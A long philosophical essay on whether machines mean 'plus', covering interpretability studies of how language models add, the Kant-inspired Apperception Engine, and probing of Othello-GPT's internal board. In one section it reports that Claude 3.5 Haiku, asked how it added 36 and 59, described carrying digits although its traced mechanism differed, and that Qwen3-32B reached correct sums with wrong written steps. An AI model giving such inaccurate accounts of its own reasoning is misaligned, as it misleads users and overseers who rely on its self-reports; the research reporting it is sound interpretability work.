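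If a robber threatens to shoot a customer unless the bookkeeper says that 68 plus 57 is 5, she ought to say it, even though it is false. Daniel Whiting, who defends the normative view, replies that other considerations can override the obligation not to misapply a word. This reply is coherent, since the obligation to keep a promise can also be overridden. But the obligation then looks very much like the ordinary duty not to mislead people, which doesn't come from the meaning of "plus".

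Glüer and Wikforss also distinguish between norms that follow from a word's meaning and norms that give the word its meaning. The dispute about Kripke mostly concerns the first kind. Sellars and Brandom hold that rules of inference give words their meaning, so they could concede that meaning imposes no duties and keep the rest of their theory.

If the critics are right, a machine can mean plus without being under any obligation. That removes one requirement, but Hattiangadi and the other critics agree that whatever makes "plus" mean plus must still distinguish 125 from 5, and every other right answer from every wrong one. According to the objections about finite dispositions and mistakes, dispositions can't make that distinction.

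### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Unlike a pocket calculator, a language model adds by a program that nobody wrote. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of research it published in 2025, explains that models develop their own strategies during training and that their developers do not understand most of what the models do. An engineer who wants to know whether a model is running the addition program has no specification to consult.

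The researchers therefore tried to work out the program by examining the internal workings of a model called Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train more interpretable components to approximate parts of a model, substitute them for those parts, and trace how the altered model arrives at its output. The elements they trace are called features, and each becomes active for a recognisable kind of input or output, such as a number that ends in 9.

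The researchers found two main pathways running in parallel when Haiku completed "36+59=". One estimated the sum's rough size, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature that works like one entry in an addition table, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Many people also know the single-digit table by heart, but on paper they get the tens right by carrying, whereas Haiku used an estimate.

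The table entry for 6 and 9 was active in texts that contain no plus sign. In one example, Haiku had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has the function they ascribe to it, and that Haiku had not simply memorised "36+59=95".

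They then asked the model to explain how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. This account of how it had got the answer was false, because when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same parallel pathways as before. They suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do sums by a separate process.

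### Numbers on a dial

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three mid-sized models and found that their activations represent numbers along a helix. As a number increases, its position moves both around the helix and along its length. They propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm, and tested this by altering activations and observing how the answers changed.

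The idea is easiest to see with a dial that has ten positions. A model can place a number $a$ on a circle of period $T$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right).$$

With $T = 10$, adding one is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 36 ends in 6 and so lies at 216 degrees, and 59 lies at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. The digit 5 lies at 180 degrees, and it is the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95.

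One dial gives only the last digit, so a model needs several. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes how an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, uses circles with different periods. To add 6 and 8, the module computes in parallel the remainders when the answer is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. Together with the results from the other circles, these remainders determine the answer, 14.

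Not everyone thinks models have a general method. Nikankin and others, cited by Barman and colleagues, found that models solve arithmetic with a large collection of rules of thumb.

### Longer sums

Barman and colleagues tested how well such methods generalize to longer sums than those used in training. Llama-3.2-1B, one of several models they tested, was trained on numbers of up to 15 digits. It got 94% of sums right within that range, 0.1% with numbers of 16 or 17 digits, and none with 18 or 19. For another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers added a signal showing which digits belong in the same column. Its score on numbers three or four digits longer than any in its training rose from zero to 34%.

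A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. One trained to find the last digit of the sum inside Llama-3.2-1B succeeded 13% of the time, when guessing would give about 10%. After the model had extra training designed to make it represent numbers better, the probe succeeded 85% of the time, but the model still failed on longer sums.

In another experiment, models received an explicit rule for adding one column at a time, much like the schoolbook method, and were asked to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90.

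Barman and colleagues say that the plus and quus problem predicts the collapse on longer numbers. This seems wrong, because Kripke's argument doesn't imply that anyone will make mistakes. The sceptic challenged the bookkeeper despite the correct answer of 125, and could equally challenge a model that added thousand-digit numbers perfectly. The experiments do show that the methods these models learned have a limited range, and that a correct answer is poor evidence of which method produced it. Even the limited range is a little hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, because longer sums test a model's ability to represent long numbers as well as its ability to add them. The models also had no tools such as a calculator.

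### What finding the mechanism settles

Someone who has traced a model's circuits knows much more than someone who has only seen its past answers. If Haiku had a component that checked for numbers of 57 or more and switched the output to 5, the researchers would have had a good chance of finding it, since they plotted the activity of features over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They found features that respond to sizes and last digits. These findings let us predict what the model would output for sums nobody has tried, and they rule out Kripke's original quus as a description of what the model is disposed to do.

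The sceptic can still appeal to sums that are too large for the mechanism. A machine might add using only dials, where the longest period is 1,000 and all the shorter periods divide it exactly. It gives 95 for 36 + 59, but it gives 300 for 700 + 600, because 1,300 and 300 are at the same position on every dial. An engineer who understands the dials completely can predict this output, but still needs some further reason to call it an error. The machine may be supposed to start again after 999, just as a clock is supposed to start again after twelve and makes no error when it shows one o'clock two hours after eleven.

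Quirke and Barez analysed a very small network that adds five-digit numbers. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports that it failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 has to pass through four digits. The network still computes some function without mistakes, namely the one that matches all its outputs, including those for these sums. Those outputs count as errors because people wanted the network to add.

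Identifying a mechanism therefore describes a disposition in much finer detail, but it does not answer Kripke's question about correctness. For a language model, as for the small network, the most obvious source of a standard of correctness is the people who train it. Anthropic's developers didn't intend Haiku to use estimates and last digits, but they certainly wanted it to give the sum and not the quum. However, a standard that comes from the developers' intentions gives the model derived content at most, and the sceptic will ask what fact makes it true that the developers meant plus.

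That last question is a reason not to use Kripke's argument against machines in particular. If neuroscientists traced the bookkeeper's neurons and found one pathway for size and another for last digits, they could predict her answers better but would be no closer to refuting the sceptic. Few people would conclude that she had never meant anything by "plus". Anyone who draws that conclusion about a model needs to identify something she has that the model lacks.

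One possible difference is that a person can treat her own answer as wrong. If she writes 115, she can add the columns again, notice that she forgot to carry, and cross it out. Burgess remarks that we can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying, though he adds that a person's reply wouldn't settle what she means by "multiplying" either. We can now ask a chatbot, but Haiku's reply shows that a chatbot's answer may misdescribe what happened inside it. The method Haiku described is still a good way to check that 36 + 59 is 95. A person who gets 95 by taking 1 from 96 may also defend the answer by carrying, and her defence is sound even though she didn't get the answer that way.

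A model might therefore use the schoolbook rule to correct its answers even if it doesn't use the rule to produce them. But Qwen3-32B got 66 sums right without carrying out the steps correctly, so written working isn't enough to show that a model does this. A better test would be to change a digit in a written step and see whether the model corrects the step, changes its final answer to match, or gives the same answer despite the discrepancy.

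## The Apperception Engine, a program built from Kant's theory

The Apperception Engine is a program that takes a short series of sensor readings and produces a small theory of what objects there are, how they are related and how they change. It prints its rules in a form people can read, whereas researchers had to work out from Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations how it adds 36 and 59. Richard Evans built the program with colleagues at DeepMind, Imperial College London and two other universities, and later described its design as a reconstruction of the first half of the *Critique of Pure Reason*.

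For Kant, apperception was a thinker's self-consciousness. In *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the word for something less demanding, "the process of assimilating sensory information into a coherent unified whole". This difference matters in judging whether the program does what Kant thought a mind must do.

### What Evans takes from Kant

Evans makes the philosophical case for the program in a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited by Kim and Schönecker. He thinks Kant asked what a system has to do before it can represent an object at all, whether truly or falsely. In his view, this question comes before the one that philosophers who study knowledge usually ask, which is what makes a belief count as knowledge. He means Kant's question to apply to any physical system, not only to people.

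Evans answers that the system must unify its intuitions. An intuition, in Kant's sense, represents one particular thing, or a particular feature of it at a particular time, such as the dirtiness of this jumper this morning. Evans holds that experience is just unified intuition, although he mentions a weaker view on which unity is necessary but not sufficient. If the stronger view is right, a program that unified its intuitions properly would have experience of objects. Experience in this sense can be mistaken, so the account allows for misrepresentation.

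Evans holds that intuitions need judgments to unify them. Suppose someone has an intuition of a jumper and an intuition of dirtiness. According to Evans, it takes a judgment such as "Some jumper is dirty" to settle which is the object and which is the feature, because one intuition falls under the judgment's subject and the other under its predicate. Time raises a similar problem. Someone looking over a large house sees the roof and then the door, although both were there throughout. Evans thinks that to represent one state as really following another, she needs a rule by which the first leads to the second.

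| What the system represents | The judgment it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A feature belongs to an object. | A subject and a predicate | Some jumper is dirty. |
| One state follows another. | A causal rule | If someone wallows in mud, their clothes go from clean to dirty. |
| Two states exclude each other. | An exclusive "or" | Every piece of clothing is either clean or dirty. |
| Two states exist at once. | Two causal rules, one in each direction | The sun affects the moon, and the moon affects the sun. |

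Evans calls the requirement about simultaneous states the most controversial, and he left it out of the program. Kant scholars also disagree about the causal rule for succession. Béatrice Longuenesse thinks someone who perceives a succession is committed only to looking for such a rule. Her reading is easier to believe, since people often notice that a light has gone out before they have any idea why.

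### How the program works

The program receives readings that are already in symbols, such as "sensor a is on". Its designers also tell it that no sensor is both on and off. Otherwise it could explain any series of readings by supposing that every sensor was always both. It then goes through the following steps:

1. It sets limits on the theories it will consider, including how many objects, properties, relations and rules a theory may contain. It starts with low limits and raises them.
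2. Within each set of limits, a general-purpose solver chooses some initial facts, some rules and some constraints. A causal rule gives what will be true at the next time step if certain conditions hold now. A constraint says which facts exclude one another. The theory may include objects and properties that no sensor detects.
3. The program runs the theory forwards from the initial facts. A fact persists until an incompatible fact replaces it.
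4. It rejects the theory if the result leaves out any of the readings, or if the theory fails one of four unity conditions.
5. It keeps the cheapest theory that passes, and continues until it runs out of time.

If $I$ is the set of initial facts, $R$ the set of rules, and $n_r$ the number of conditions in rule $r$, then the cost of a theory is

$$|I| + \sum_{r \in R} (n_r + 1).$$

So a theory is cheap if it has few initial facts and few, simple rules.

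The unity conditions are Evans's version of Kant's demand that representations belong to one experience:

- Spatial unity requires that, at every step, a chain of relations links each object to every other. These relations need not be literally spatial.
- Conceptual unity requires every property and relation to appear in some constraint, as "on" does in "every sensor is either on or off".
- Static unity requires the facts at each step to satisfy all the constraints and all the rules about what holds at the same time.
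- Temporal unity requires causal rules to connect each step to the next.

The program doesn't have to check temporal unity separately, because running a theory by its causal rules guarantees it.

### Two sensors and a hidden object

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two sensors, a and b, over ten time steps, with some readings missing. One theory adds a third object, c, and arranges all three in a ring, with b to the right of a, c to the right of b, and a to the right of c. At the start, a and b are on and c is off. At each later step, every object takes the state its left-hand neighbour had at the previous step.

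| Step | Reading of a | Reading of b | a in the theory | b in the theory | c in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missing | missing | on | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | on | on | off |
| 5 | missing | on | off | on | on |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | on |
| 7 | on | on | on | on | off |
| 8 | off | on | off | on | on |
| 9 | on | missing | on | off | on |
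| 10 | missing | missing | on | on | off |

In this theory a single "off" travels round the ring, and neither sensor registers it when it reaches c. The theory matches every reading and fills in the six missing ones. It has six initial facts, three about which objects are on or off and three about which are neighbours, and two rules, one that passes "on" to a neighbour and one that passes "off". Each rule has two conditions and a conclusion, so the theory's total size is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12.

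Other theories also fit the readings and satisfy the unity conditions. One, of length 16, has no hidden object, and each sensor cycles through three internal states on its own. In another, of length 17, the sensors move along a ring of hidden cells that are permanently black or white. The program ranks the theory with c higher only because it is shorter.

Nothing in the readings shows that c exists. If a and b were attached to two separate lamps on timers, the theory would be false about the lamps but would still predict every reading. This would be a clear case of misrepresentation, provided the theory is about the lamps at all. The example also resembles the choice between plus and quus in that the past readings fit several theories. The program chooses among them by length because its designers built it that way.

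In a harder version of the task in Evans's chapter, the program must work out the order of events. Each reading is a shade of grey, and fifty readings arrive one at a time, like glimpses of the house. The program has to decide whether each reading belongs to the same moment as the one before it, which gives 2⁴⁹ possible groupings. A small neural network sorts the shades into two classes, and the rest of the program looks for rules about those classes. The program again adds a hidden object, and it must give that object a particular shade at every moment because Evans follows Kant in requiring that a judgment have some intuition behind it.

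### Results from 2019 to 2021

Evans and colleagues tested the program on 356 tasks. In most, it had to predict the last step of a series, and in the occlusion tasks it had to fill in the positions of objects while they were out of sight. A task counted as solved only if the program got every hidden value right.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of eleven cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours (cellular automata) | 256 | 97.3% |
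| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% |
| Letter sequences from intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7% |
| Cells detected by both light and touch sensors | 20 | 85.0% |
| Moving objects that sometimes hide one another | 20 | 90.0% |

One of the harder letter sequences begins b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, b, e, b. The middle letter of each group of three moves through the alphabet, but the run of five b's hides this pattern. The researchers call the program's score on letter sequences human-level, and cite a study in which 25 students attempted a set of such problems known as the Blackburn dozen. The comparison is quite loose because the program attempted thirty sequences. It also received the order of the alphabet in advance.

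Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020, *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*) also helped the program by giving it a different series of limits for each kind of task. The program can generate its own limits and would eventually reach the same ones, but it finds good theories sooner with the tailored series. It had only four hours for each task, so the tailoring probably affected its scores.

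For comparison, the researchers trained two kinds of neural network on the same tasks, a simple one with two layers of twenty units and a recurrent one designed for sequences. They also tried always predicting the same value, and always predicting that nothing would change. All four methods did much worse than the Apperception Engine. However, each network learned only from the single short series it had to continue, which contained less than 300 bits of information on average. The comparison shows that the program can learn from very little data, but it provides little evidence about present language models, which have already learned from vast amounts of text before they are given a puzzle.

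In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system to find out what it contributes. The introduction to the 2019 paper says that the researchers switched off each of the four unity conditions, but the reported ablations cover only two of them, along with two other parts of the program:

| Version of the program | Cellular automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
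| Without conceptual unity | 5.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Without spatial unity | 95.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Without the preference for cheap theories | 96.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |
| Without the check against the readings | 5.1% | 3.0% | 4.6% |

Spatial unity made almost no difference. Without it, the program solved one fewer of the thirty letter-sequence tasks. Removing it couldn't have affected the music tasks, because the information the designers supplied about notes already guaranteed spatial unity.

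Conceptual unity made a very large difference, but for a reason that has little to do with Kant. In the program's language, a fact persists until an incompatible one replaces it. Without constraints, no facts are incompatible, so a sensor that has been on counts as on forever, even after it goes off. The result shows that this language needs constraints, but it is weak evidence that any mind needs them, because a different language might handle change in another way.

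A theorem in the same paper also raises doubts about how much the unity conditions achieve. Evans and colleagues prove that for every series of readings, some theory satisfies all four conditions. Suppose that a sensor goes on, off, on, off, on, off, on. A theory can include seven internal states, one for each step, each leading to the next. For spatial unity, it can add an object called the world and place the sensor in it. This theory is unified, but it only lists the readings. At the eighth step it wrongly predicts that the sensor will stay on, because no state follows the seventh. The unity conditions do not rule out such theories, and the program avoids them because it prefers shorter ones.

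Later work made the program more tolerant of noise and added the neural network that handles shades of grey. Most AI research since then has focused on much larger neural networks, which learn from text and images without Kant's conditions built in. The Apperception Engine is therefore more useful as a test of Evans's reading of Kant than as a guide to what current systems can do.

### Whether the program judges anything

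In a cellular automaton task, the program starts without information about which cells are next to each other. In one example, it constructed a relation that matched the arrangement of all eleven cells and used it to predict their behaviour. On Shea's causal account, this match could be a structural correspondence that the program exploits, as a person exploits the correspondence between a map and a town. The program might then represent which cells are neighbours, but a causal theorist could explain why without Kant's theory.

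It is less clear that unity itself gives the program's states any content. The theory of the ring would fit three lamps or three people passing a ball, if they produced the same readings. Evans deliberately avoids starting from a relation between a mind and an existing external object, because he thinks a theory of intentionality has to explain that relation. This demand is reasonable, but his unity conditions explain at most how a system could represent two sensors as belonging to one world. They don't explain why that world contains lamps and not people. In the experiments, the researchers settle this by choosing what to encode.

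Another objection is that the program's designers imposed the unity conditions. Evans answers this well by pointing out that Kant didn't think a mind learns its basic forms of combination from experience, because it needs them to have experience at all. Evans adds that Kant was asking what any agent must do to make sense of its input, not which concepts babies are born with. If these conditions apply to every mind, having them built in doesn't count against a machine.

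The more serious objection is that the program doesn't recognise its rules as rules. Evans writes that an agent "binds itself to a rule" when it judges, and that this makes the connection between its intuitions necessary and not merely habitual. The program stores its rules as data, so the solver can compare sets of rules and reject some of them. A frog can't do this with the standard by which its detector counts as misfiring. However, the program starts afresh with each series. If someone adds a reading that contradicts the previous theory, the program can search again and find a different one, but it keeps no record that the earlier theory was wrong. It also can't evaluate whether a short theory is more likely to be true, because the preference for short theories is part of the search code.

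The version that tolerates noise comes somewhat closer to judging. It can keep a simple theory that leaves a few readings unexplained, with a penalty for each, which amounts to treating those readings as errors. In tests on ten simple series, Evans and colleagues found that it was still 88% accurate when they had mislabelled 30% of the readings, whereas the original version did no better than chance after any mislabelling. A person who distrusts a sensor can often do more, such as point out that it got wet and then check it. The program only weighs the number of unexplained readings against the length of the theory, at a rate its designers chose.

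Evans could reply that these are things a thinker does later. In his account, the unifying of intuitions happens below the level of conscious thought, and has to happen before there is a person who could do it deliberately. This fits Sellars's view that a child makes inferences before she can criticise them. Evans also distinguishes combining representations from being able to attach "I think" to each of them, and he follows Kant in treating combination as more basic. But even if self-consciousness depends on combination, combination may not be enough for it. Evans requires the program to combine representations but not to attribute them to itself, so it carries out only part of what Kant meant by apperception.

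Tobias Schlicht discusses a similar gap in the opening chapter of Kim and Schönecker's volume. He doubts functionalist interpretations of Kant, and quotes Henry Allison's complaint that describing cognition as information processing leaves out its "self-conscious, apperceptive character". Allison was criticising Brook, but the complaint also applies to Evans's program. Schlicht leaves open whether a broadly naturalist theory could account for this character, and he doesn't conclude that no machine could have it. But he asks whether cognition might depend on the biochemistry of a living organism. If it does, no logic program could be enough, however well it unified its readings.

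Schlicht adds that "intelligence" is an awkward word for comparing Kant with AI research. AI researchers often use it for the ability to achieve goals in many environments. When Kant calls a being an intelligence, he implies that it is free and can determine its own actions. The Apperception Engine could therefore do very well on every letter sequence without being an intelligence in Kant's sense.

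### Classifiers and the forms of judgment

Evans's program at least produces sentences with a logical structure. There is a Kantian argument that a neural network that classifies images doesn't even do this. Kant thought every judgment has a form, which he described under four headings. A judgment concerns all, some or one of its objects. It affirms or denies something, or places its object outside a class. It has a subject and a predicate, makes one claim conditional on another, or sets out exclusive alternatives. It presents its content as possible, actual or necessary.

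Suppose a network receives a photograph and outputs 0.93 for "dog" and 0.07 for "cat". An engineer may read this as "This is a dog", as "This is probably a dog", or as "This looks more like the dogs in the training set than the cats". The first two judgments differ in how firmly they assert that it is a dog, and the third is also about the training set. The argument is that if nothing in the network determines which of these judgments it has made, it has made none of them, and the engineer supplies the judgment.

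The requirement that the network's scores add up to one doesn't by itself give it an exclusive "or", because a designer can impose this arithmetic on any two labels, including "dog" and "pet", which don't exclude each other. For the scores to count as a disjunctive judgment, the system would presumably have to use the exclusion, for instance by concluding that an animal isn't a cat after learning that it's a dog. A network that only sorts photographs has no further step in which to use the exclusion.

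Evans's division of labour partly supports the argument. In his program, the neural network only decides which shades fall under which concept, and the judgments are the rules and constraints that connect the concepts. The rule that "on" passes to the right is a conditional about all the sensors, and "every sensor is either on or off" is an exclusive disjunction. But the program has only some of Kant's forms of judgment. Its language has no sentence meaning simply that some sensors are on, and no way to mark a claim as merely possible. If judging required all the forms, the Apperception Engine could not judge either.

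The argument is much weaker against neural networks in general. A classifier's output lacks a definite form because the system does so little with it. If a larger network used the same output to draw conclusions and rule out alternatives, the output could have a logical role, even if nobody had coded that role as a rule. Language models produce sentences in all of Kant's forms, but a model could produce the word "if" without treating what follows as a condition. Researchers can test this, for example by giving a model a conditional about unfamiliar objects and checking which conclusions it draws when the condition is true, false, or unknown to the model.

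## Othello-GPT and the maps inside language models

The Apperception Engine prints the objects in its theory, including any that no sensor detects. A neural network does not, so researchers have to search its activations to find out whether it encodes something unseen. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) searched the activations of Othello-GPT, a small network with the design of a language model, trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They wanted to know whether it had learned only correlations between moves or also kept track of the board.

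### A network that never saw a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Suppose black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at D6. This traps the white disc on D5, which turns black. White can now play at C4, C6 or E6. The network receives only the token "D6", which does not specify the colour of D5, but C6 is a legal reply only because D5 is now black.

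The network's vocabulary had sixty tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues gave it no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

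The network could not have memorised every game, because there are far too many. As a further check, Li and colleagues trained a network without any games that open at C5, one of black's four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. Some of the test positions may have appeared in its training data, since different moves can lead to the same position, but the test sequences of moves had not.

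### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of every square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% when applied to a network with random parameters. This control matters because even a random network preserves some information about the moves it receives. Simpler linear probes, which use weighted sums of the activations, always had error rates above 20%.

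Next, the researchers altered the activations until the probe decoded a board that differed in one square, then let the network continue. If they turned D5 back to white in the example above, C6 would become illegal for white, while D3, D7 and F5 would become legal. A network that used the encoded board should change its predictions accordingly.

They tested this on 1,000 positions, counting the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal ones it missed. Measured against the edited boards, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position before the edits and 0.12 after. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Memory of similar games is a poor explanation of that result, since no training game contained such a board.

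A single edit was often not enough, since later layers could still draw on unedited information about earlier moves. In one example, the next layer restored the square's original colour, so the researchers repeated the edit in later layers until the new colour persisted.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had done badly. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. When they trained linear probes to look for "mine", "yours" and "empty", the probes were almost perfect:

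| Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white and empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white and empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours and empty | 99.6% |

This made it much easier to edit the board. If $x$ is the list of activations at some layer and $v$ is the direction that the probe associates with "D5 is mine", the researchers could replace $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

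where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Adding such vectors at each layer left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edits. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "my piece" succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

The Othello-GPT experiments are still unusually informative, though they are several years old and the model is tiny by present standards, because the rules of Othello determine the correct board for every list of moves. Researchers rarely have a correct answer like this to check their findings against when they study models of ordinary text.

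### From decoding to representation

A successful probe doesn't by itself show that a network represents anything. A written list of the moves in a game carries complete information about the board, because the moves determine the board, but nobody would say that the list keeps track of square D5. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) points out that a sophisticated probe might likewise recover the moves from Othello-GPT's activations and compute the board from them, using rules the probe learned in its own training. The poor results on the random network make this less likely. But even if Othello-GPT does encode the board, it might not use the encoding.

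A probe's findings also depend on what researchers look for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that predicts gravitational forces and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers could describe this unit as an awkward encoding of distance or as a natural encoding of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for deciding when a pattern of activations represents a property of an input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as conditions that philosophers with different theories of representation can share, not as a complete theory. She also describes how to test each one.

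**Information.** Let $Z$ be the owner of the disc on D5 and $h$ the activations. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is the amount by which knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h).$$

D5 is never empty, so if each player owns it half the time, $H(Z)$ is one bit. A probe's average error in bits is at least the remaining uncertainty, $H(Z \mid h)$. If a probe always gave a probability of 0.9 to the true owner, its average error would be $-\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.15 bits, so the activations would carry at least 0.85 bits about D5. The probes for Othello-GPT were accurate enough that they easily met this criterion.

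To test whether the network uses its information about D5, a researcher should make the activations less informative about that square while leaving other information alone, then check whether the predictions get worse in the expected way. After black opens at D6, the network should become less certain about C6, D3, D7 and F5, but not about C4 and E6, which are legal whoever owns D5. If it becomes uncertain about every move, the edit has probably damaged information about other squares. Li and Nanda and their colleagues edited the activations to change the owners of squares, rather than to remove information about them. Their edits also made particular new moves appear in the predictions, which is good evidence that the network uses the information.

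Harding's test for misrepresentation starts from a mistake by the network. Suppose that late in a game the network predicts an illegal move and its activations encode D5 as held by the wrong player. If correcting only the encoding of D5 removes the illegal prediction, then the activations had misrepresented D5. The editing experiments instead started from correct encodings and made them disagree with the moves played. That is probably enough to show that misrepresentation is possible in principle, which is all Harding requires. The network trained on championship games would be a better place to look for misrepresentations that occur without editing, because about one in twenty of its top predictions was illegal.

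*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, arguing that representing and misrepresenting do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures. It also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task, so that a network represents D5 only for the purpose of predicting moves, which makes such claims less general. The first objection may justify leaving error out of a laboratory test, but not out of a theory of content.

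### What the encoding is about

Harding's criteria presuppose that the relevant property is who owns D5, whereas a causal account of content should explain why it is that property and not another. Suppose M is the activation state in Othello-GPT that the probe classifies as "D5 is mine". M might be about D5 or about a pattern in the list of moves.

Dretske's notion of indication doesn't settle this. M occasionally occurs when D5 belongs to the other player, so it doesn't strictly indicate the owner of D5. If indication doesn't require certainty, M indicates the owner, but it also indicates the pattern in the moves.

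On Fodor's account, M seems to be about the moves. A list of moves would produce M even if nobody had ever put a disc on a board, whereas a board can affect the network only through a list. The board's effect therefore depends on the list's effect, and not the reverse. Neander's account probably gives a similar answer, because training shaped the early layers to respond to lists. (She could reply that these layers respond to lists only as a means of responding to the board, as the frog's eye responds to light.)

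Millikan would look at the later layers, which use M to predict moves. In training, M helped those layers predict correctly when the player to move owned D5, so the natural candidate for M's content is that this player owns D5. Shea's account also supports the view that M represents the state of the board. Training gave the network the task of predicting legal moves, M correlates with ownership of D5, and the encodings of the squares together correspond to the board position. The edits show that the network exploits these relations. Ownership of D5 also explains why M affects whether the network treats C6 as legal, and does so much more simply than the alternative description of M as responding to a complicated pattern in up to sixty moves. Egan would again reply that this simplicity is a feature of the explanation and does not show that M has that content.

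It is hard to choose between the two contents because the board always matches the moves when everyone follows the rules. If a player forgets to turn over the disc on D5, the board no longer matches, but the list of moves is the same as in a correct game, and so is M. M is then wrong if it is about the plastic disc and right if it is about the position that the rules determine. The second content seems to fit the network trained on random games better, since a program generated those games without any plastic discs. M would then be about the state of a game, much as a blindfolded player's thought can be about a position that nobody has set up on a board.

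### Tracking the board or predicting the next token

A sceptic can object that none of this shows that encoding the board is M's function, since training compared the network's predictions with legal moves and never compared M with a board. Emily Bender and colleagues made a broader form of this objection in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots" that reproduce statistical patterns in text without understanding it.

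Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. Pumping blood is a means to an animal's survival, yet it is still the heart's function. Similarly, training may have preserved the board encoding because it improved the predictions. They admit that training, unlike random mutation, adjusts parameters in whatever direction reduces error. But this difference doesn't seem to matter for teleosemantics, which is about why a feature persisted, not how it first arose.

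So M can have the function of tracking D5 as well as helping to predict tokens. If the network tracks the board only as a means to prediction, though, we should expect it to do without the board where an easier method works, and this seems to happen late in a game. Nanda and colleagues found that from around the thirtieth move, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common as the board filled up and most empty squares became legal moves. The encoded board also became less accurate, but edits to it still changed the predictions, so the network was still using it. The researchers suggest that the network has several methods that work in parallel.

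The two networks that Li and colleagues trained also used their boards differently. When the researchers measured how much each square affected a prediction, the squares that mattered in the network trained on random games were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as they would for a player trying to win. This supports the view that training gives the encodings their functions. The view also fits the fact that nobody designed either network to encode a board, so any function M has didn't come from a programmer who intended it to stand for D5.

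### A wider case for internal representations

Othello-GPT is the main example in Goldstein and Levinstein's argument that language models represent the world. They draw five conditions from theories of representation: internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, share a structure with what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five. They do not conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires, because that would also require stable dispositions to act, and the evidence for those was inconclusive.

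Some of their evidence comes from ordinary language models. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, and words for the direction of the 1. After examples of only some directions, the model could name the others. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found that probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 models, which had been trained only on text.

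The maps of places are good evidence that the models' activations carry information about location, but a probe's success doesn't show that a model uses that information. One could test this by moving a city in the model's activations and checking whether the model's answers about distances and neighbouring countries changed to match. The grid experiment supports a shared structure between direction words and actual directions. But GPT-3 also did well when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched the usual directions. The relations among its direction words therefore fit more than one arrangement of actual directions, and something else has to connect "north" with north. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that structure alone may not determine what a state refers to.

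They also concede that Othello is a rather special case. Its rules, like a grammar, allow some sequences of moves and exclude others, so a network can model the game without modelling any physical process.

### Whether larger models share one map

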